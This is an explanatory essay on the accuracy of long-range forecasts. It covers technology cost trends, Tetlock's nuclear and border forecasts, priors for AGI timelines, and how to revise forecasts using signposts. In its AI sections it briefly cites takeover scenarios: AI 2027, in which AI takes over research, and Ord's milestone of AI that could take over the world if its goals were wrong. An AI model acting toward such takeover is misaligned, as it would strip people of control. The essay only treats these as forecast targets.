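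The cost of primary aluminium fell by only about 2% a year, with a noise of 0.08. A twenty-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about two, which is much better than a factor of eight. But the drift is so small compared with the noise that the forecast's skill is about −9%, meaning that a forecast of no change would do slightly better.

In the transistor case, skill rises with the horizon, from about 80% at one year to 96% at twenty, although the error also grows. For weather, skill falls with the horizon because the weather keeps returning to its long-run average, whereas technology costs have no such average. So a forecast may become less accurate at longer horizons while becoming more useful compared with the obvious alternative.

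Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar modules in 2030. Modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and they gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The forecast is wide by an engineer's standards, but it would be precise enough for many decisions about power stations.

### Which trends they tested

The study started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave out nuclear power, and forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The remaining technologies also have years of records, which people seldom keep for a product that fails. The results are therefore good evidence about technologies that are already improving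 steadily, but weaker evidence about those that people only hope will improve.

Production may be harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate, but warned that they had no good error estimates for this. The extrapolation will be much too high, since solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of the energy the world uses.

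A forecaster can also use an explanation of why costs fall. Engineers have done this since the 1930s with "experience curves", in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. For solar modules, each doubling cuts the cost by about 23%. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the hindcasts with this method on 51 of the technologies. The experience curve did only slightly better than the simple trend over time, even though they gave it the true future production, which no real forecaster could have known.

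The reason is that total production usually grows very smoothly. Let $r$ be its yearly growth in logarithms, and let $\omega$ be the change in log cost for each unit of that growth. If $r$ is steady, the cost changes by

$$\mu = \omega r$$

every year, which is just a trend over time. For solar modules $\omega = -0.38$ and $r = 0.318$, so $\mu \approx -0.12$, exactly the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. The two methods give different forecasts only when production suddenly speeds up or slows down. A government that is thinking of ordering ten times as many panels would need the experience curve, but it would also need to know that making more panels causes the lower cost. Part of the connection may run the other way, because people buy more panels when they get cheaper.

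### First arrivals

None of these forecasts was about when a technology would first exist, because a cost record can't begin until somebody has made and sold it.

We can sometimes use a trend to forecast when something will first happen, if we know the threshold the trend has to reach. Farmer and Lafond set the threshold by imagining a rival to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost had no trend up or down. If solar's cost falls 10% a year, it takes about eleven years to close the gap, so the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% in about 2024.

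For an AI that can do research without people, we can extrapolate the cost of computing, but nobody knows how much computing such an AI needs, or whether computing is what it lacks. Suppose two forecasters agree that the cost will fall by 30% a year, but one thinks the AI needs a thousand times as much computing as the other does. If they both expect it to arrive when the computing becomes affordable, their dates will differ by

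$$\frac{\ln 1000}{-\ln 0.7} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

Better data on the trend wouldn't bring them any closer together.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Political forecasts have a worse reputation. In Tetlock's study, 284 experts struggled to beat base rates and well-informed outsiders. People often say the study showed that they did no better than random guessing, but it didn't, and Tetlock and his co-authors now say that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. The study also had almost no data on forecasts more than five years ahead.

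As a side project, Tetlock had asked some forecasters about the next 10 and 25 years, and the last of their answers could be checked in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores these forecasts. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. They also estimated how likely it was that any terrorist group would do so. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away.

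Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if the topic was a large part of their work. There were four nuclear experts in 1988, and eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts in 1997. The table gives average Brier scores; lower scores are better.

| Topic and horizon | How often it happened | Always stating that rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
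| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

From these scores we can work out roughly how skill declined. The nuclear experts' skill was about two-thirds at ten years and a half at 25, while the non-experts' fell from a third to a fifth. On borders, experts and non-experts alike had a skill of about a third at five and ten years, but only about an eighth at 25. The baseline was hard to beat because it used the rates at which events actually happened, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

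The nuclear experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, so they weren't simply rating every country as likely to do so. The non-experts' averages were 52% and 13%. When experts gave a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the experts did better on nuclear weapons because bomb engineering is much better understood than border politics. They also think that answering a few questions might reproduce much of the experts' judgment: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or other countries could pressure or pay it to stop.

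These results are easy to overinterpret. Only three countries on the list became nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests in 1998, so those two cases were not independent. The five-year nuclear scores depend on a single event, Pakistan's tests, which came soon after the 1997 forecasts.

The researchers list other weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters had about a minute for each country. The scale went up in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it down to zero, and 65% of answers were zeros. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters some chance of success, and they say the result came from easy questions in "a placid period of history".

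The forecasts of nuclear war show that which group scores better can depend on one event. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, even with the same reasoning.

Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curves beyond the data and project that, a little after fifty years, the border forecasters will score no better than someone who always says 50%. That standard is easy to beat, since at 25 years always saying 50% scores 0.25, while the base rate scores 0.17. The forecasters' scores had already worsened to 0.15 by then, so they would probably stop beating the base rate much sooner than fifty years.

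### Why there are so few good records

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be, but he could learn very little from old forecasts.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others expected a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If the early internet counts as such a store, this forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980, one forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. To check it, researchers would have to agree on where each city ends, and the available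 counts were for other years.

Most forecasters also left out probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser seldom found a baseline to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether the successful ones had been hard to make. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

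Even if a study avoids all these problems, a method that does better than another may just have attracted better forecasters, unless the researchers assigned forecasters to methods at random. Muehlhauser's last worry was about relevance, because Tetlock's questions had clear answers and usually a base rate, while a foundation deciding on a grant often has neither.

He did find a little evidence on shorter horizons. Tetlock later ran a large forecasting tournament and called its best performers superforecasters. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were hardly better than chance at saying which of two outcomes was more likely. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. So how far ahead people can forecast better than chance depends on who is forecasting as well as on the subject.

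Long-range forecasting works for some questions and not for others. We can be almost certain that there will still be mountains in Switzerland in 2050, but nobody can name the winning lottery numbers for any Saturday that year. A study of whether long-range forecasting works in general could therefore get either result, depending on the questions chosen. It is more useful to ask which questions have been predictable, for whom, and how far ahead.

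### Grading the futurists

Professional futurists have made many predictions, but few can be scored fairly. Graders of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions have put his accuracy anywhere from under 10% to 86%, mainly because they disagree about how close a prediction has to be to count. Neither figure measures his skill. The graders had no baseline, and an 86% success rate is unimpressive if the predictions were easy. Kurzweil also seldom gave probabilities, and a 7% rate could be excellent if he had said the predictions were unlikely to come true.

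One of his clearer predictions, made in 2001, was that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's life expectancy every year. In the United States, life expectancy rose by only about two years over the decade. Someone who had assumed the previous trend would continue would have been nearly right.

In this case Kurzweil predicted that a trend would speed up, although he is sometimes described as extrapolating trends. Farmer and Lafond tested only forecasts that extrapolate trends, so their error factors don't apply to a forecast that AI progress will accelerate, even if all the data behind it come from a smooth curve.

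### Forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI have tended to underestimate its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists many questions about the coming decades, some of which could be checked in 2025. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the AI specialists had given it 8.6%.

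The forecasters also predicted how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The superforecasters gave the results that AI achieved chances of between 7% and 20%, and the specialists gave them between 21% and 44%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. As with nuclear weapons, knowing the subject seems to have helped.

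All four results depended on how fast the same kind of AI improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasts looked only three years ahead, so they tell us little about how accurate forecasts are at twenty years. They also don't show that we should move every predicted AI date earlier. The enthusiasts whom Vinge's acquaintance complained about in the 1990s had been predicting AI too early for thirty years. But anyone who gave the Olympiad result only a 2% chance has good reason to spread their next forecast over a wider range of outcomes.

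### Choosing a baseline

A forecast's skill depends on its baseline, so someone who wants to make forecasters look good can choose a weak one. In 1980 forecasters predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion. An error of 4% over twenty years looks impressive, and against a baseline of no change the forecast has very high skill. But the population was growing by about 1.8% a year in 1975, and

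$$4.1 \times 1.018^{25} \approx 6.4$$

so anyone with a calculator could have done almost as well.

A fair baseline is the best simple forecast that somebody could have made at the time. What that is depends on the question:

- For something that grows or shrinks steadily, such as population or the cost of transistors, continue the trend.
- For something that usually stays as it is, such as a border, predict no change or use the past rate of change.
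- For something that recurs, such as a flood or a recession, use the base rate.

If two of these seem reasonable, it is best to try both. In the aluminium example, a forecast of no change does slightly better than the trend, even though the trend looks like the natural choice.

The baseline should use only what people knew when they made the forecast. A base rate that includes later events makes forecasters look worse than they were, as it did for the nuclear experts. We should also choose the baseline before looking at the scores. Otherwise we may be tempted to try different baselines until we get the result we expected.

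Farmer and Lafond offer their formula as a baseline for judging other cost forecasts. If an energy agency's experts spend a year forecasting the price of solar panels and are no more accurate than this formula, which uses only five numbers and a straight line, their customers should know.

The first arrival of a technology has no past trend to extend, so we have to use a base rate from similar predictions. If experts made forty predictions of breakthroughs by dates that have now passed, and ten were right, a quarter is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next one will be right. But the forty have to include predictions of breakthroughs that never came, which people quickly forget.

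### Famous hits and misses

Muehlhauser noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. It is easy to find old predictions that now look brilliant and others that look ridiculous, and people quote a few of whichever kind supports their view on whether such forecasting works.

Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one of them will have a perfect record. If we hear only about that person, we may think she is good at forecasting, even though her next ten answers are no more likely to be right than anyone else's.

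Failed predictions get selected in the same way. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. People repeat the story because he was so wrong and because he disproved the prediction himself. Hardly anyone repeats the predictions of engineers who said in 1901 that some problem would take fifty years and were right.

A famous prediction taken from a list of history's best or worst predictions is almost no evidence about forecasting, because whoever made the list already knew how each one had turned out. A prediction's success or failure is more informative if someone found it by scoring everything the forecaster published that year.

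## Writing and revising a forecast that stays wide

Muehlhauser could score very few old forecasts because the people who made them had left out definitions, probabilities and baselines. A forecaster today can include all three, even for an event as uncertain as a take-off. She can work in six steps:

1. Define the event so clearly that people will later agree whether it happened.
2. Estimate its *hazard rate*, the chance that it happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.
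3. Repeat the estimate with different models and combine the results.
4. State the result as percentiles instead of a single date.
5. Name *signposts*, which are observable events, chosen in advance, that would change the forecast or trigger an action.
6. Revise the forecast when a signpost appears, and also when one fails to appear.

### Defining the event

Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what it means. In 1988, the question of whether India would "become a nuclear power" within ten years would have failed, because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without declaring that it had weapons. The researchers therefore asked about a declaration and a nuclear test.

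"AI will take off by 2035" fails the clairvoyance test. A better question is whether a named index of AI capability will rise more in some twelve-month period before 2036 than in the five years before that period. Even that question would need a rule for how to resolve it if the index's publisher closes down.

A precise question may miss what matters. For example, many forecasters have estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but the answer may depend on a few jobs in which employers keep people for legal reasons. Ord defends vaguer terms in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. He compares us to hikers climbing towards a cloud, who can't say at which step they enter it but still have good reason to rope themselves together for the part with poor visibility. He grants that such terms become less useful as we get close. A forecaster can ask both precise and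 vague questions, as long as she explains why she expects the answers to agree.

The definition should include any conditions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Suppose a reader accepts a 60% chance on that assumption, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay the event past 2027. Her overall estimate is then $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$, so she should think the event probably won't happen that year.

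### Starting from a hazard rate

As in the earthquake example, an event with the same chance $f$ each year happens at least once in $T$ years with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

With a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over a century is about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common mistakes, adding up the yearly chances to get 100% and treating the risk for the whole century as if it were still about 1%. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people in their study who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised it too little for the longer periods.

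For an event that has never happened, nobody knows $f$. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to start. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at first that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then $1/(n+2)$. This is his *rule of succession*. To find the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials, multiply the chances of failing each time and subtract from one:

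$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+2} \times \frac{n+2}{n+3} \times \dots \times \frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

People usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Researchers have therefore had 70 years to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Assuming they haven't yet succeeded, the rule gives a $20/91$, or 22%, chance that they will within the next 20 years.

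Someone else may object that the serious attempt began around 2012, when neural networks started to outperform other methods. She counts only 14 failures and gets $20/35$, or 57%. Both forecasters claim to know nothing except the number of failures, but one thinks AGI will probably come within 20 years and the other thinks it probably won't. So ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, and a forecaster has to argue for her starting point.

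### Arguing for a starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows what is wrong with Laplace's rule here. Before the first trial, the rule gives success a 50% chance. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. If she had counted in months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. (The unit hardly matters after so many failures. Counting the 70 years in months leaves the 20-year chance at 22%.)

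Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial by looking at similar projects. If that chance is $1/N$, the simplest version of his method gives

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

for the chance of success in the next $m$ years after $n$ failures. Laplace's rule is the case $N = 2$. The table applies the formula to the next 20 years.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
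|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

The start date made a large difference under Laplace's rule, but it now matters much less than the choice of $N$. Davidson favours values of $N$ between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. One reason is that fewer than one invention per century has transformed work as much as AGI would. He also lists eleven ambitious technologies that scientists set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years. He calls all these arguments weak. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 implies even odds of success within 299 years. That seems slow compared with the 75-year median, but the list includes only projects that succeeded.

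Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, because AI research now involves far more people and computers than it did in 1956. If each fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power counts as a trial, a decade of fast growth contains many trials. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He weighted each of these models at 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The combined estimate was about 8%, and estimates from other inputs he found plausible ranged from 1% to 18%.

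The weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster had given Laplace's rule and the 1-in-300 model equal weight. Laplace's rule gave 70 straight failures a chance of $1/71$, or 1.4%, while the other model gave them 81%. By now her weight on Laplace's rule should have fallen from 50% to about 2%, and her combined forecast for the next 20 years should be about 5%.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objected that the idea of a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense, let alone giving it a probability. Davidson's answer is that we needn't believe in the trials, which are just a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require. He argues that other ways would give similar results if one chose the inputs the same way.

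A more serious weakness is that the method ignores how close AI already is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today most of the missing evidence would raise those estimates. His 8% is still a useful starting point for working out how much evidence a different forecast requires. To get from 8% to 60%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 17 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't.

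### One probability or a range of them

Some people think it is a mistake to settle on a single number such as 8%. Most people would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin they know is fair and for a bent coin they have never tossed, although they know much more about the first coin. Defenders of *imprecise probabilities* say that a forecaster should express this difference by giving a set of probabilities that includes every value she has no good reason to exclude. If she can't say why $N$ should be 100 instead of 1,000, she should say that the chance of AGI in the next 20 years is somewhere between 2% and 11%. When new evidence arrives, she revises every number in the set.

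Giving a range of probabilities stops a forecaster from claiming precision she doesn't have, but she still has to choose the ends of the range, and she may have no better reason for 11% than for 12%. A very wide range also narrows slowly as evidence comes in, and if she allows every probability between 0 and 1, no amount of ordinary evidence will rule any of them out. Another problem is that we can't give a range a Brier score. A defender of ranges can reply that if her evidence doesn't support a single number, she shouldn't invent one just so that we can score her.

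In practice, a forecaster can publish both, as Davidson did. We can score the single number later, and the range shows how much it depends on debatable inputs. (The range also matters for decisions, since a plan that is best at 11% may be a waste of money at 2%.)

### What the percentiles show

A forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which it has a 10% and a 90% chance, and the 80% interval runs between them. The *mode* is the single most likely year.

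Ord compares these for Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting powerful AI soon. The table gives both men's forecasts as Ord reported them in March 2026.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology |
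| 10th percentile | 2027 | about 2029 |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90th percentile | after 2050 | about 2126 |

The two events differ, so we can't read the eight years between the medians as pure disagreement.

Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave the event only a 27% chance of happening by then. Someone who hears "most likely 2028" may expect it by that date, even though he thought it probably wouldn't have happened yet. Giving his median, four years away, is a little better. But Ord thinks nearly everyone would take "four years" to mean three to five. Kokotajlo's forecast was much wider, with a 10% chance that the event would come within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25. He gave a 28% chance that it would come during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that.

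Ord suspects that some arguments about AI are between people describing different parts of the same distribution. For example, one person says AI could transform the world within a few years and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both would be right under Ord's own forecast.

### Does disagreement justify a wide forecast?

Ord argues that the lasting disagreement among experts should lead us to a broad distribution. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must think that equally clever and well-informed people have very little chance of seeing things more clearly than she does, although this happens about half the time. Many experts' own forecasts are also wide. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

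To follow his advice, we should average the experts' probabilities instead of their dates. If one expert is sure that AGI will arrive around 2030 and another is sure it will be around 2050, the average date is 2040, which both of them reject. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of arrival around 2030 and a 50% chance around 2050.

But experts can disagree for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If they have roughly the same information and make random errors in turning it into numbers, Tetlock and colleagues recommend an average. If they have different information, an average can be badly wrong. Suppose two doctors both know that 10% of patients like theirs have a certain disease. Each runs a different test and gets a positive result, which is three times as likely if the patient has the disease as if they don't. Each doctor separately says 25%. Someone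 who knows about both tests should multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by three twice, and say 50%.

Tetlock and colleagues tried a method that allows for this on their old forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders. With enough forecasters, it did best at five and ten years, but at 25 years a simple average was slightly better. They suggest that specialised knowledge was less useful at that range, and that most of the remaining disagreement was noise. This gives some support to Ord's approach for distant dates, but the samples were small.

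We can also give more weight to people with better records. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to listen to the leaders about next year, but we can't tell from eighteen months of rapid progress whose forecasts for 2045 are best, because a group that always expects fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast.

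Ord's argument seems weakest where we can assess the experts' reasons ourselves. If one of two engineers has misread the plans for a bridge, her opinion shouldn't widen our estimate of how much weight it can carry. A forecaster should therefore correct the mistakes she can find, allow for different definitions, and keep her forecast wide enough to cover the remaining disagreements. Many remain for AI, partly because nobody has measured quantities such as how much improvements in AI speed up research, and no single person can judge all the relevant fields.

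### Choosing signposts and revising

A useful signpost is much more likely in some futures than in others. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast take-off a 20% chance. She names a milestone for the end of next year, and thinks it has a 60% chance of happening if take-off will be fast and a 20% chance if it won't. Her odds are 1 to 4. If the milestone happens, she multiplies them by three, because it is three times as likely if take-off will be fast. The new odds are 3 to 4, and the new probability is

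$$\frac{3}{3+4} \approx 43\%$$

If the year ends without the milestone, she has to lower her forecast. The chance of missing it was 40% if take-off will be fast and 80% if it won't, so she halves her odds of a fast take-off to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Beforehand, she gave the milestone a 28% chance of happening. Since $0.28 \times 43\% + 0.72 \times 11\% = 20\%$, she expects her forecast to stay the same on average. It would be a mistake to raise it if the milestone happens but leave it alone if it doesn't.

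She should write these numbers down before the milestone is reached, because afterwards an enthusiast can easily persuade himself that it was decisive, and a sceptic can just as easily decide that it was bound to happen anyway.

New evidence may also widen a forecast. According to a reply at AI Futures Project, uncertainty about a milestone should shrink on average as data come in, but could easily grow. If progress is slower than expected, probability shifts to later years, and a wider range of years becomes plausible.

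One real revision followed a November 2026 report by METR on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks. METR concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

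We can judge a revision like this by asking how strong the evidence would have to be. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60% has multiplied her odds by 3.5, so she must think METR's result was 3.5 times as likely in a world where such an AI arrives in 2027 as in one where it doesn't. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so hardly any outsiders can check how reliable the estimate is. That is a good reason to revise the forecast less than one would with the full data.

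Evidence published the same month points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on tests implied. Naam thinks the tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. His data come from different companies and measure a different thing, so both he and METR could be right. A forecaster who revises a forecast in response to one of these reports should also revise it in response to the other.

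### When forecasts swing

Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five, according to Forethought. Some people would take this as proof that the forecasters had no idea what they were doing.

But a moderate amount of evidence can move the date a long way. With a constant hazard rate, a median of 50 years means a chance of about 1.4% a year, or 7% within five years, while a median of five years means 50% within five years. To go from 7% to 50%, a forecaster has to multiply her odds by about 14. Four surprises would be enough if each was twice as likely if AGI was near as if it was far off, and the forecasters saw several surprising advances in that time.

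We can learn more from the pattern of the changes than from their size. Good forecasters' changes, like those in the wheat price, have no predictable direction. A long series of small moves towards earlier dates would therefore suggest that forecasters kept reacting too little, while a few large jumps after surprising news would look more like proper revision. The first and last figures can't show which happened. Todd's finding that most forecasters remained too slow suggests that at least some reacted too little.

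Too much movement is also a bad sign, and we can measure it. Take a forecast of a yes-or-no event that starts at $p$ and ends at 0 or 1 when we learn the answer. If the changes along the way are unpredictable, their squares should add up on average to

$$p(1-p)$$

For a forecast that starts at 20%, this is 0.16. Moving from 20% to 43% uses up about 0.05. A forecaster who goes up to 43%, back to 20% and up to 43% again has used up nearly all of it and still doesn't know the answer. One such case could be bad luck, but if she does this on most questions, she is overreacting to the news.

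We have to apply this test to the probability of an event by a fixed date, because the median date moves even when the event doesn't happen. Under the rule of succession, the median wait after $n$ years of failure is $n+1$ years. In 2026 the rule gives a median date of 2097 for AGI, and if 2027 brings no success, the median becomes 2099. A forecaster who is revising correctly may therefore move the date back a little each year, even for a technology that people joke is always twenty years away.

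The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo began writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year, 2027 was close to his median. He later shifted to later dates. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update again moved the group's dates for AI researchers earlier. These revisions concern different milestones, so we can't simply add them up.

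### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the subjects who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm, besides signalling a fire, lets everyone know that everyone else knows about it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expected no event to do this for AGI, and thought that people waiting for one would wait until it was too late.

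The reaction to METR's report partly fits Yudkowsky's argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. They may have been waiting for a respectable source to cite. He also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The episode also counts against Yudkowsky, because one report did change many people's forecasts at once. But these were mostly people who already worried about AI, and sceptics said the report left out too much.

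Signposts can partly replace an alarm. If a ministry has agreed in advance what it will do when a certain milestone is reached, nobody has to risk looking foolish by acting first. The milestone has to convince only the people who signed the agreement, not everyone.

A signpost is useful only if forecasters can tell whether it has been reached. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete in 50% of attempts. In May 2026 METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours with its existing tasks. A forecaster who had chosen "AI can do tasks that take a month" as her signpost could no longer use that measure to tell whether AI had reached it, but the measure's limits would be a poor reason to revise her forecast in either direction.

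There was already a deeper problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They therefore added other measures, including revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, they take the speed-up minus one and ask how long it takes to double. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, and automation corresponds to five times as fast, the quantity has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings. At six months each that is a year and a half, and at a year each it is three years. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

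It is sensible to choose several measures in advance, because a forecaster who looks for a new one only after the first fails may be tempted to pick whichever supports her existing view.

### How to recognise a bad forecast

False precision is easiest to spot when a forecaster names a single year. If asked for the dates by which she gives the event a 10% and a 90% chance, she either has no answer or gives a range that her headline left out. Ord says that people treat a named year as the date when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expected this to happen to *AI 2027* because many news outlets had reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction.

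A detailed scenario also lets readers look for the step that wouldn't work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific story is valuable even if the story is unlikely. Detail doesn't make a scenario more probable. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of happening as written.

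A forecast's terms are vague if two people can agree about everything that has happened and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI, while Ord set the bar somewhat higher. Someone who had forecast "AGI by 2026" without defining AGI could choose whether to claim success or keep waiting.

It is harder to recognise someone who keeps her forecast wide only to avoid being proved wrong. One sign is that she can't name anything that would change it. Another is that, over many forecasts, almost no outcomes fall outside her 80% intervals. About one in five should, so the intervals are too wide.

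The *logarithmic score*, which Tetlock and colleagues used alongside the Brier score, shows how the extra width affects a forecaster's results. A forecaster who gave probability $f$ to what actually happened scores $-\ln f$, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the next ten decades a 10% chance of containing the event. She scores 2.3 whichever decade it comes in. A colleague gives the first decade 40% and divides the rest equally among the other nine. He scores 0.9 if the event comes in the first decade and 2.7 if it comes later. Over many such questions, her even spread scores better only if the event comes in the first decade less than about 23% of the time.

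## Working out what an uncertain forecast is worth

Brier scores measure how accurate a forecast is, but a forecast is only worth paying for if it could change what somebody does. Even a perfect forecast of rain is worth nothing to a postwoman who does her round in all weathers and always carries a raincoat, while a mediocre one may be worth a good deal to a farmer deciding whether to cut his hay tomorrow. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a shareholder, who can't gain from learning something about a company unless it changes her decision about selling.

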